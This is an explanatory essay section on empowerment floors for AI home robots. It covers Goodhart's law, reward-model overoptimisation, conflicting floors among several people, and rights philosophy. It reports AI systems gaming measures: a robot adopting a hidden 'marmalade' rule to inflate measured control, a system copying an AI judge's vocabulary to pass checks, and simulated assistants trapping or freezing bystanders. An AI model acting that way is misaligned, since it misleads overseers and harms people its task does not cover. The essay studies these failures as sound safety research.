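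### A thousand plans and a faulty measure

Suppose the robot has 1,000 plans to choose from, and each would actually leave the person with 1 bit of empowerment. The robot's measurement of each plan has a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. About 23 plans then appear to meet a floor of 2 bits, and the robot picks the one with the highest reward among them. Those 23 measurements are too high by about 1.2 bits on average. If the robot maximised measured empowerment instead, it would pick the plan with the largest error, about 1.6 bits. The person ends up with 1 bit either way. With a perfect measure, the robot would have found that no plan meets the floor.

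The table shows how often the robot would still choose a plan that leaves only 1 bit when it can also choose from 100 plans that really leave 3 bits. In the second row, the measure is exact except for a fault that makes it read 10 bits for one in every 100 plans of each kind.

| Errors in the measure | Maximise the measure | Floor of 2 bits, reward unrelated to control | Floor of 2 bits, plans with less control always earn more |
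|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | almost never | 19% | always |
| One plan in 100 reads 10 bits | 91% | 9% | always |

With normal errors, the maximiser does best, because a real difference of 2 bits is larger than almost any error. With rare but large errors, it picks a plan whose score is faulty, and 10 of the 11 such plans leave the person with 1 bit of empowerment. The floor admits the same 10 plans, but it also admits 100 good ones.

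The last column describes the cleaning robot, which earns more reward by blocking doors. In that case, one plan that passes by mistake is enough to make the constraint fail, because the robot will choose it over every plan that passes correctly. So the usual argument for constraints assumes that the task's reward doesn't favour the plans the measure gets wrong.

### Control the person doesn't really have

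Errors needn't be random. Some come from the definition of the measure, and a robot can exploit them at almost no cost.

Plan A earns 10 units of reward and leaves two rooms open. Suppose the robot also adopts a private rule that it will clear two more rooms if the person says "marmalade". As with the keypad code, this option counts towards channel capacity even though the person doesn't know about it, so their empowerment rises to 2 bits. They never say the word, so the robot never has to clear the rooms and still earns 10 units, compared with 7 for plan B, which actually leaves four rooms open. A robot that maximised empowerment could adopt the same rule, but it would have no reason to prefer it to opening the doors.

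Although effective empowerment would exclude a word that the person never says, it does count influence that the person doesn't know about. Suppose they take one of four mugs at random every morning, and the robot uses the mug to decide which of four rooms to leave open that evening. The choice of mug carries 2 bits of information about which room will be open, even though three of the four rooms are shut each evening.

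Human power handles both cases better because it measures how likely the person is to get what they want. Someone who doesn't know about the mugs has a one in four chance of finding any particular room open, so their human power over the four rooms is log2(4 × 0.25²), or −2 bits. But the robot could still make up the total with trivial choices, such as by handing the person a tablet with four wallpapers, as with the remote control for the lamps.

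Language models already pass tests without getting better at the task being tested. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that repeatedly revised its own prompt to satisfy an AI judge. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but made the system no better at its job of identifying defects.

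### What the errors look like

Several theorems show when selection by a faulty measure does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the true goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

They model optimisation as discarding every option with M below some threshold. A floor does the same, so their results apply to it directly if the robot's choice among the remaining plans is unrelated to the errors.

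The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors are normally distributed, an error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two. If they follow a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, such as eight, however large the error already is.

| True goal | Error | What happens to the goal as the threshold rises |
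|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it started |
| No lower limit | Power law, with the most extreme errors for the worst outcomes | Can fall without limit |

In the first three rows, the error is independent of the goal. The last row is a worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed, in which the error still averages zero at every level of the goal. An empowerment measure could resemble this worst case if the plans that disempower people most are also the strangest, where the robot's model of the person is least reliable.

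As a rough guide for errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against keeping fewer than about half of the options when the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.9, or fewer than 14% when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This suggests that the value of τ matters less than the share of plans that pass. A floor of 2 bits is a mild test if most plans in a house meet it, but if only one in 1,000 does, it selects for errors about as strongly as hard optimisation would.

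Measuring control in bits helps a little, because overcounting outcomes by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 10 bits. If the robot's overcounting factor follows a power law, the error in bits is exponentially distributed, which is the case where the goal levels off instead of falling. That protection disappears if the largest errors occur where the person has the least control.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. Their results bear on whether a designer should add a safety margin to τ. When both the goal and the error are normal and the goal varies more, the average goal among the surviving options grows in proportion to the threshold m:

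average G ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. If true control has a standard deviation of 1 bit across plans, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, and the two are unrelated, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Raising an already high threshold by 1 bit then gives the person about 0.8 bits more true control, so adding a margin to the threshold works.

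In the second case, the goal's value can't fall below zero, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal's value is smaller. The average value of the goal shrinks as the threshold rises. For one setting of the power law, doubling a high threshold cuts that average to a quarter. A designer who raised τ to be safe would make the person worse off. We don't know which case fits empowerment better, because nobody has measured how its errors are distributed.

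### Where optimisation turns harmful

Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law geometrically. They describe each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat sides. The true reward and the proxy, meaning the reward the agent actually optimises, each correspond to a direction through this shape. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy increases the true reward at first. Once the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along it, and this new direction may reduce the true reward.

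In a simplified example with two coordinates, a robot can open up to one door and install up to three gadgets, and it can do either partially. The measure counts the door and each gadget as 1. The person actually gains 2 from the door and loses 1 for each gadget, because the gadgets get in the way.

- A robot that raises the measure as fast as possible works on doors and gadgets equally until the door is open. The measure is then 2 and the person has gained 1.
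- After that it can only add gadgets. The measure rises to 4, while the person's gain falls to −1.
- A floor of 2 on the measure allows one door and one gadget, which is worth 1 to the person. It also allows two gadgets and no door, which is worth −2. If gadgets interfere less with the robot's task, the robot picks the gadgets.

So a floor can leave the person worse off than full maximisation, even when it is set at the level where a maximiser should have stopped. Stopping early works in this example because of the route the robot took to that level.

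Karwowski and colleagues turned early stopping into a rule with a guarantee. The agent stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below a limit that depends on the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the example, that angle is about 72 degrees and the limit is 1.34. The robot gains 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so it stops after the first.

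In tests on small simulated worlds with randomly drawn rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule. With the rule, this never happened, but the agent gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates the angle.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study much more capable agents. They consider objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, and prove a lower limit on the information about people's preferences that a safe one must contain:

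information ≥ D / p

The number p is the best chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. D measures how far the required level of performance exceeds what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues think this requirement would be prohibitive for an agent that manages a company's software.

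Calling part of the objective a constraint doesn't avoid this result. A designer could build a minimum number of open doors into the objective by giving a terrible reward to every outcome with fewer, and the theorem would still apply. The theorem doesn't cover a rule about actions, such as never pushing furniture into a doorway. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption to groups of similar outcomes, but people's real preferences are probably more regular than either version allows.

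Their second result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. However little information an objective contains, some objective with that much information does better than uninformed behaviour, provided the agent stays close enough to its default behaviour. The proof assumes that some default behaviours are better than others, and it doesn't establish how close the agent must stay. The protection comes from limiting what the agent can do with a flawed objective, and a minimum requirement alone doesn't impose that limit.

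Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Part of their case is that severe failure is plausibly the default, which is hard to assess without knowing what kinds of errors real systems make. Their narrower claim that the point can't be located in advance is more convincing, since experimenters have found such points by checking results against something better than the measure being optimised.

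### Experiments with language models

None of the experiments below measured human empowerment. They come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) introduced an inexpensive way to study how this training goes wrong. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. Researchers can then optimise the proxy score and measure how the gold score changes.

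In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) constrained the proxy. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward compared the wording of the model's reply with that of a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. For evaluation, they used an average of other text-quality metrics in place of human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell. They called the turning points "proxy points" and used them as thresholds in three ways.

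| Design | What training aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stay close to the original model, with both rewards at or above their proxy points | Nearly the best, though one reward drifted past its proxy point |
| Exact target | Stay close to the original model, with both rewards at their proxy points | Slightly better than the floor at the end of training |
| Cap | Maximise the rewards, with neither above its proxy point | Worse than the other two, with unstable training |

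The floor and the exact target both beat ordinary training with fixed weights on the two rewards. When training ran three times as long, the exact target held up better than ordinary training. Setting its thresholds 10% too high or too low made the results worse. The best thresholds depended on each other, so finding each one separately gave worse results than finding them together.

This is good evidence that a constraint can work better than maximising a flawed measure, but the rest of the objective was unusually harmless. It only kept the model close to where it started, so nothing rewarded the model for searching more widely for replies that scored well by mistake. A cleaning robot's task reward would encourage that kind of search. Moskovitz and colleagues also needed access to the evaluation score to find the thresholds, and they say that all their methods share this weakness.

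*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for a constrained method from that work, tested on a larger language model with a gold model as the judge. The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change, so constraining a proxy does not ensure that the quality it represents stays constant.

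They argue that this happens because training moves the model toward answers unlike any the proxy learned from. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two answers was better 76% of the time when the answers used familiar word choices, but only 58% of the time when the word choices were unfamiliar. Guessing would give 50%. Their own method, which penalises unfamiliar choices directly and leaves the scores of familiar ones unchanged, reached the highest gold scores in the comparison. The equivalent for an empowerment floor would be to forbid any kind of plan for which nobody has checked the empowerment measure.

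Staying close to familiar behaviour doesn't help when the measure is wrong about something common. Wahi shows this with an example of five possible outputs, whose true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. At first the system produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, for an average value of 0.31. One faulty measure overrates the two rarest outputs, and the other overrates the most common one. Wahi compares ways of optimising each measure but doesn't test a floor. The last column of the table adds one, with the system discarding outputs that measure below 0.8 and keeping the rest in their original proportions.

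| The measure overrates | Average value at first | After fully maximising the measure | With a floor of 0.8 on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare outputs | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| The most common output | 0.31 | 0 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the floor works very well because the best output also passes and is far more common than the overrated ones. In the second row, the floor does better than maximising but worse than no selection. It would do no better than maximising in that row if some other reward were highest for the worst output that passes.

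### When a floor is the more robust choice

A floor resists Goodhart's law better than a maximised objective when many plans really meet it, the measure's worst errors are rare, and the task gives the robot no reason to prefer plans that pass only because of those errors. The last condition holds fairly well for the robot that clears boxes out of a corridor, but not for the cleaning robot, which therefore needs other safeguards as well as the floor.

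Raising the floor is one option if the errors are roughly normal, but the margin has to grow with the number of plans the robot can search. If plans really leave 1 bit and the errors are 0.5 bits, a threshold of about 2.5 bits wrongly passes one plan in 1,000. Reducing that to one in a million requires a threshold of 3.4 bits, and one in a billion requires 4 bits. No plan in the eight-room house can leave more than 3 bits, so a robot that searches a million plans would need a floor that no plan can actually meet. This is a reason to limit the search as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends controlling how strongly a flawed reward influences the choice among candidates, instead of searching harder.

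Using several measures is more efficient. If a plan has to pass three estimates with independent errors, the expected number of false passes among the 1,000 plans drops from 23 to about 0.01, while 93% of the plans that really leave 3 bits still pass. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that cautious use of several reward models always reduced overoptimisation in one standard RLHF training method, and that adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. But Dai and colleagues warn that several models can overrate the same unfamiliar answers. Likewise, if all three estimates give credit for the secret word, they are no better than one.

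Designers can also look for plans that wrongly pass the empowerment test before the robot finds them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to answers found by optimising against it, while still fitting the data on people's preferences. Similarly, a second system could search for plans that meet the empowerment floor with little effort, and people could check whether those plans would give them the control that the measure indicates. These checks would have to continue after deployment, because the robot's plans will change and the old checks may not cover the new ones.

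Some limits don't require an estimate of empowerment. Wahi notes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty on changes in behaviour. For example, an agent with no access to a file of answers can't copy from it. Similarly, a robot that physically can't enter the hallway can't stack chairs against the front door, however wrong its measure of empowerment is. Wahi adds that passing a check proves only what the check tests, so a clear front door doesn't show that the person can get into the bathroom.

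## What happens when the floors of several people conflict?

A home robot often shares the house with several people, and perhaps only one of them is its user. Helping that person can take some control away from the others. If each person has a floor, the robot may have no plan that meets all of them, and somebody has to decide what it does in that case.

### Helping one person at another's expense

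In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues studied what happens to people an assistant isn't trying to help. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk toward their own goals, and neither person's reward depends on the other's. The assistant can move boxes and learns by trial and error to increase the user's control.

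The simulation estimates a person's empowerment by trying each first action the person could take, letting everyone move at random for several steps, and comparing where the person ends up. Yang and colleagues call a bystander disempowered if the bystander's expected empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that does nothing or acts at random.

In one grid, the user started boxed into a corner. The assistant pushed a box into a position that trapped the bystander in a hallway, and never pulled it back. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In a version where the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so more and more often, although its objective covered only the user.

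Yang and colleagues also generated 400 layouts. Bystanders lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of them, depending on what the assistant maximised and what it could do. These rates don't apply to ordinary homes, because the researchers designed the generator to hem the user in with boxes. The effect also requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

The paper's Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which the bystander must lose out. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ bits. If the trained assistant makes η more trade-offs than the reference assistant would, the bystander loses at least ηδ bits through them. For example, two extra trade-offs at half a bit each take at least 1 bit from the bystander. If the assistant's other behaviour gives back at most 0.6 bits, the bystander is at least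 0.4 bits worse off. The theorem mostly just adds up these losses and gains, and it doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to prefer trade-offs. The evidence that assistants do learn this comes from the experiments.

In another layout, the bystander starts out trapped and the assistant never frees them. They would also stay trapped if the assistant did nothing, so by that comparison they have lost nothing. Under an absolute floor of 1 bit, their confinement would count as a shortfall, whether or not the assistant was obliged to fix it.

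Yang and colleagues then tried having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This largely worked, although they had expected it to fail. They moved the goals and a key around one layout to make 110 versions, and an assistant whose objective covered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 versions and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user's reward fell significantly, while the bystander's rose.

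All these assistants maximised an objective, and none had to respect a floor. The study is therefore good evidence that supporting one person's control can damage another's, but it doesn't test how well floors would prevent this. In the hallway example, a floor at the bystander's starting level would have ruled out the push and still let the assistant step aside. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment gives no such protection, because 4 bits for the user and none for the bystander add up to more than 1.9 bits for each.

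### When no plan meets every floor

Suppose Maya and Tom share a house, and each has a floor of 2 bits. A burst pipe has put several rooms out of use, and the robot has three plans for rearranging the rest.

| Plan | Maya | Tom | Total shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Maya | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Favour Tom | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Split | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

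Every plan leaves somebody below 2 bits, so the floors rule out all three. The robot will still do something, even if it just stands in the hall, so its designers need a rule for choosing.

If the robot minimises the total shortfall, the three plans tie. The task reward would probably break the tie, so whether Tom or Maya gets only 1 bit could depend on which plan makes the cleaning easier.

If the robot minimises the worst shortfall, it chooses the split, which leaves both people below the minimum even though it seems fair. Sometimes this is the worst outcome, as in Frankfurt's medicine example, where giving everyone four units meant that all ten people died. Similarly, if a person needs 2 bits to be able to leave the house, the split traps both people instead of the one who would be trapped under either of the other plans.

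A priority order avoids ties. If Maya's floor comes first, the robot considers Tom's floor only when choosing among plans that meet Maya's. There might be a good reason for this order. For example, Maya might use a wheelchair and find a blocked door harder to cope with. Without such a reason, Tom loses every conflict because of an arbitrary setting.

The robot could also stop and ask Maya and Tom, who may know things it doesn't, such as that Tom will be away all week. They may also think of a plan that isn't on its list, such as having the robot favour each of them on alternate days. Each would then have 2 bits on average, but one of them would have only 1 bit on any given day. Asking takes time, though, and the robot needs a safe way to wait and a rule for what to do if they disagree.

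Designers can prevent some of these conflicts by setting each person's floor no higher than the empowerment that person would have if the robot did nothing. Doing nothing then meets every floor. But such a floor gives little protection to someone who would have little empowerment without the robot.

Long and Martinet (2016) take another approach in a proposal about economic development. They treat floors and ceilings on measurable quantities as minimal rights for every generation, and choose their levels by taking into account how much welfare is lost by granting them. For Maya and Tom, the highest floor both could have is 1.5 bits. Lowering the floors to that level makes the split permissible, but the robot shouldn't be the one to decide to lower them.

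### Adding up power across people

Another option is to combine everyone's control into one number and apply a single floor to that. Heitzig and Potham combine people's human power with this formula:

P = −log2 of the sum, over all people h, of 2^(−ξ·I_h)

I_h is the human power of person h, and ξ (xi) is a positive number. Each person contributes one term to the sum. The term shrinks as that person becomes more powerful, and P rises as the sum gets smaller. Each additional bit of power halves a person's term if ξ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if ξ = 2. A person who already has a lot of power has a tiny term, so giving them more hardly changes P.

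If the bits in the example are human power, the choice of ξ decides how the robot treats Maya and Tom:

| Plan | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour Maya or Tom | −log2(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.68 | −log2(1/64 + 1/4) = 1.91 |
| Split | −log2(2 × 2^(−1.5)) = 0.50 | −log2(2 × 2^(−3)) = 2.00 |

P is higher for the unequal plans when ξ = 1 and higher for the split when ξ = 2, with the switch at about 1.76. At both values, moving a bit from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P if the total stays the same. But here the total is 4 bits under the unequal plans and 3 under the split, so the robot has to weigh equality against the extra bit.

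Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from several axioms. One is that adding an all-powerful person to the group must leave P unchanged. Another is that no gain to one person, however large, can make up for some losses to an equally powerful person. The second axiom leads to a result about a person's last bit. Suppose k + 1 people each have 1 bit, and the robot takes one person's bit to help the k others. If

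k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

then P falls, whatever the others gain. Before the change, the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 under this condition. Afterwards, the person with no bits contributes 1 on their own, and the others still contribute something, so the sum has gone up.

With ξ = 2, gains to three other people can't justify taking someone's last bit, but gains to four can if each goes from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting one person's last bit requires a ξ of about 10 against gains to everyone else in a town of 1,000, and about 33 against gains to everyone else in the world. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but a moderate ξ gives an individual in a large group little protection.

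A floor on P has the same weakness above the last bit. If n people start with equal power and P must not fall, the AI can take up to log2(n)/ξ bits from one person if the others gain enough, though taking the full amount would require enormous gains. With ξ = 2, the limit is 0.5 bits in a household of two, 1.5 bits in a household of eight, and almost 5 bits in the town.

An appendix to the paper describes a constraint based on P for a robot that is otherwise helping its current user. The robot may take an action if the expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping P at its present level forever. This would stop the robot from sacrificing everyone else for its user, but it protects the group's total rather than each member. Maya and Tom would still need their own floors if neither should ever fall below 1 bit.

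### Rights that cannot all be met

Philosophers have long argued about the same problem with rights. They call a set of rights compossible if everyone can exercise their rights at once without creating conflicting duties. *The Construction of Rights* (Dowding and van Hees, 2003) examines Hillel Steiner's view that a plausible theory of justice must produce a compossible set. Steiner achieves this by defining rights over particular acts at particular places and times, and requiring that these acts not overlap physically.

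If Maya and Tom each have a general right to use a narrow hallway in the shared house, their rights can conflict. Giving Maya the hallway from eight to nine and Tom from nine to ten removes the possibility of conflict. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) argues that Steiner's requirement is stricter than necessary, because some acts overlap without interfering with each other, as when two people carry the same table.

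Dowding and van Hees object that Steiner's approach would leave people with hardly any rights. Under it, I can't have a right to post a letter at a particular box in exactly two minutes if somebody else could get there first, even if nobody else wants to. Dowding and van Hees prefer to accept that rights conflict, and to ask which rights people have and how likely they are to be able to exercise them. On their view, people can have a right that they can't always exercise. Similarly, Tom still has a claim to 2 bits when the robot can't meet it. If the robot merely lowered his floor, it would lose track of what it still owed him.

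Rights can also conflict with what everybody wants. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from the idea that some choices, such as whether to sleep on one's back or belly, belong to one person however many others disapprove. He proves that even a very weak guarantee of this kind is incompatible with always following unanimous preferences, if no preferences are ruled out.

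The best-known illustration involves two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One person, a prude, most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the other person read it. The other person most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread.

- The prude has the right to decide between reading it and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.
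- The other person has the same right about their own reading, so the other person reading it is better than nobody reading it.
- Both would rather the prude read it than the other person, so the prude reading it is better than the other person reading it.

Each option loses to another, so there is no best choice. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reconstructs a solution that Sen later proposed. It needs only one person willing to set aside any preferences that clash with how others want to run their own lives. If either person stops insisting that the prude should read the book, the one who isn't a prude may read it.

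A floor can conflict with unanimous wishes more directly. If Maya and Tom both want the robot to fill the house with scenery for a party, and this would leave each of them with 1.5 bits of empowerment, a floor of 2 bits would forbid it. Letting people lower their own floors would solve this.

Some rights conflict with each other even without a requirement to follow unanimous preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed this with rights over personal choices such as the colour of one's shirt. Suppose Maya and Tom each have a white shirt and a blue one. Maya wants them to match and Tom doesn't. If each has a right to wear the colour they prefer, given what the other is wearing, then every outcome violates someone's right, because Tom would rather change his shirt when they match and Maya would rather change hers when they don't.

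In a paper with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, Suzumura replies that the right to choose a shirt is only the freedom to pick your own. If both people choose freely, nobody has violated a right, even if one regrets the result. A right to dress differently from others means that nobody may punish you for it, but it doesn't guarantee you will succeed.

The same distinction determines whether two power floors are compatible. If the goals are to wear white and to wear blue, Maya and Tom each have 1 bit of human power. If the goals are to match and to differ, whoever dresses last has 1 bit, because they can see what the other is wearing. Suppose Tom dresses first, and Maya is equally likely to want to match or to differ. Tom then has a 50% chance of achieving either goal, so with ζ = 2 his human power is log2(0.5² + 0.5²), or −1 bit. A floor of 1 bit for both people is easy to meet with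 the first list of goals but impossible with the second, unless they agree to cooperate. Designers can therefore avoid some conflicts by counting what people can do with their own things and leaving out goals that depend on acting after someone else.

That won't remove every conflict, and changing the definition of freedom may not either. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* measured how much harm one agent could do to another. That measure is related to the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, roughly that nobody has arbitrary power over you. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this kind of freedom runs into a version of Sen's paradox too.

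Heitzig and Potham suggest that the idea of minimal individual rights could justify the strong protection they give a person's last bit. They cite *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1996), which proposes judging an outcome together with the rules and choices that produced it. By that standard, a plan that leaves Maya with 3 bits and Tom with 1 could be acceptable if Tom agreed to it and unacceptable if the robot imposed it. Measured power in the resulting house would be the same in both cases, which is one reason for the robot to ask people before breaching their floors, even when it can predict their answer.

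### Users or everyone?

The case for giving bystanders floors is strong. A user has chosen to have the robot and can usually change its settings or switch it off, but a bystander may have none of these options. The Disempower-Grid assistants blocked and froze people even though the assistants had no incentive to hurt them, so designing an assistant to help its user isn't enough to protect bystanders.

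But covering everyone is difficult. Yang and colleagues warn that even their sum would be hard to use with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take. Conflicts also become more likely as the number of people grows. If a plan has a 95% chance of meeting any one person's floor, and the chances are independent, it has a 36% chance of meeting the floors of 20 people and less than a 1% chance of meeting those of 100. In a busy train station, a robot that had to meet a high floor for every passenger might never find a permissible way to move.

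Some losses of control are also acceptable. An assistant that helps someone apply for a job makes the other applicants less likely to get it. A robot that locks the front door at night takes an option away from burglars. As Dowding and van Hees explain, theories that model rights as rules of a game mark some actions as admissible and protect people's freedom to choose among them. A floor could likewise count only the options a person is entitled to, but then somebody would have to tell the robot which options those are.

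Giving users and bystanders different floors might be a workable compromise. The user could have an absolute minimum, such as 2 bits, and could choose to lower it. Each bystander's floor would be whatever legitimate control they would have if the robot did nothing, and the user couldn't lower it. If Tom were a visitor who would have 1 bit without the robot's help, the robot could favour Maya, because it would meet her floor without making Tom worse off. The robot couldn't push a box across the hallway to free its user if that trapped someone else, even if the user had no other way to reach 2 bits, but it could step aside.

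The designers would still have to decide who counts. Heitzig and Potham expect this to become difficult in very large settings, as will questions of population ethics, such as how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Their formula assumes a fixed group, and its value depends on the size of that group. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one of them no longer counts, perhaps because they have moved out of the robot's area, P rises to 2, although nobody has gained any power. A robot with a floor on P could then take a bit from the person who remains, since P would only fall back to 1.

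## Must the AI restore control that a person lost for other reasons?

In that compromise, the user's floor and the bystander's floor differ in kind as well as height. Suppose Maya uses a wheelchair, and the eight-room house has two rooms upstairs and six downstairs. The lift fails while she is upstairs, so she can reach only two rooms, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If her floor is fixed at 2 bits, the robot has to do something about it. But if her floor is the empowerment she would have if the robot did nothing, the robot can go on cleaning, because the lift would have failed anyway.

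"Never let a person's control fall below the floor" can mean either of these. E(a) is the control Maya has after the robot takes action a, and E(∅) is the control she would have if it did nothing.

- A state floor requires E(a) ≥ τ, whatever caused the shortfall.
- A limit on acts requires E(a) ≥ min(τ, E(∅)). The robot may not push her below τ, and if she would be below τ anyway, it may not push her lower still.

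The robot could interrupt its work to carry Maya and her wheelchair downstairs, where she could reach six rooms, giving her 2.6 bits of empowerment. The table uses an assumed threshold of 2 bits.

| Robot's choice | Task reward | Maya's control | State floor | Limit on acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack chairs in front of one of her two rooms | 10 | 0 bits | forbidden | forbidden |
| Keep cleaning downstairs | 7 | 1 bit | forbidden | allowed |
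| Carry her down | 5 | 2.6 bits | allowed | allowed |

The state floor requires the robot to carry her down, even if she would rather stay upstairs and finish her book, whereas the limit on acts lets it keep cleaning, which it does because that earns more reward. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures losses in the second way, by comparison with a reference assistant, so by its measure the trapped bystander had lost nothing.

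### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers have long debated whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) compares two people who must choose between one death and five. The driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track with five workers onto a track with one. A judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages, but only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most of us think the driver should steer toward the one worker, but the judge may not frame the innocent man.

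Foot's explanation is that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody either way and should injure as few as possible, whereas the judge would injure one person in order to help others. A limit on the AI's acts turns the duty not to injure into a rule and leaves out the duty to help. But Foot doesn't think allowing harm is always less serious than causing it, since a parent who lets a child starve can be as guilty of murder as one who uses poison.

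Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases the difference on rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains his argument that your body would in effect belong to the community if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose. The same applies to control, since Maya has no real say over her wheelchair if a robot may take it whenever other people need it more.

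Shelly Kagan doubts that anyone can draw the line between doing and allowing harm. One test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This works for someone who watches a stranger drown, since the stranger would have drowned anyway. It fails for a king who refuses to feed his younger brother, who then starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test counts the king as killing his brother, when he only let him die. If we ask instead what would have happened if the agent had responded differently, the person who watches the drowning also counts as doing harm, and the distinction disappears. This criticism matters for robots because E(∅) is a test of the same kind.

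Jonathan Bennett's test is easier to compute. Roughly, an agent does harm if most of the things it could have done would have avoided the harm, and allows it if most would not. If only one of a robot's 100 possible actions would get Maya downstairs and the robot does something else, it merely allows her to stay stranded. Bennett doesn't think this difference matters morally in itself. He suggests that killing usually seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. On that view, if helping Maya is as easy as not blocking her door, the robot has as much reason to help her as it has not to block the door.

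### One person's floor against five

Suppose the lift in a care home fails and strands five residents. The robot could restart it with the battery from a sixth resident's wheelchair, but that resident could then not leave their room. Every resident has an empowerment floor of 2 bits, and being stranded puts them below it.

The robot can't meet six state floors at once, so the outcome depends on its fallback rule. If it minimises the number of breaches, it takes the battery. A limit on acts forbids this, however many people are stranded. Robert Nozick made this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under a "utilitarianism of rights", the goal is to minimise the total number of rights violations. Side constraints instead restrict what each agent may do, even when breaking them would prevent more violations by others. Nozick argues for side constraints on the grounds that people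 are not tools for other people's benefit.

The constraint can still leave one person worse off. If the robot's own heavy cart is rolling down a corridor and will block either five doors or one, the robot resembles Foot's driver and should steer toward the one. The limit on acts would need an extra rule for this case, because steering either way would violate it. The case is harder if the cart got loose through no fault of the robot. It then resembles Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the tram case, in which a bystander can switch the track. The usual view is that the bystander may turn the tram toward the one person, although Thomson later argued against it. A strict limit on acts would forbid the robot to touch the cart.

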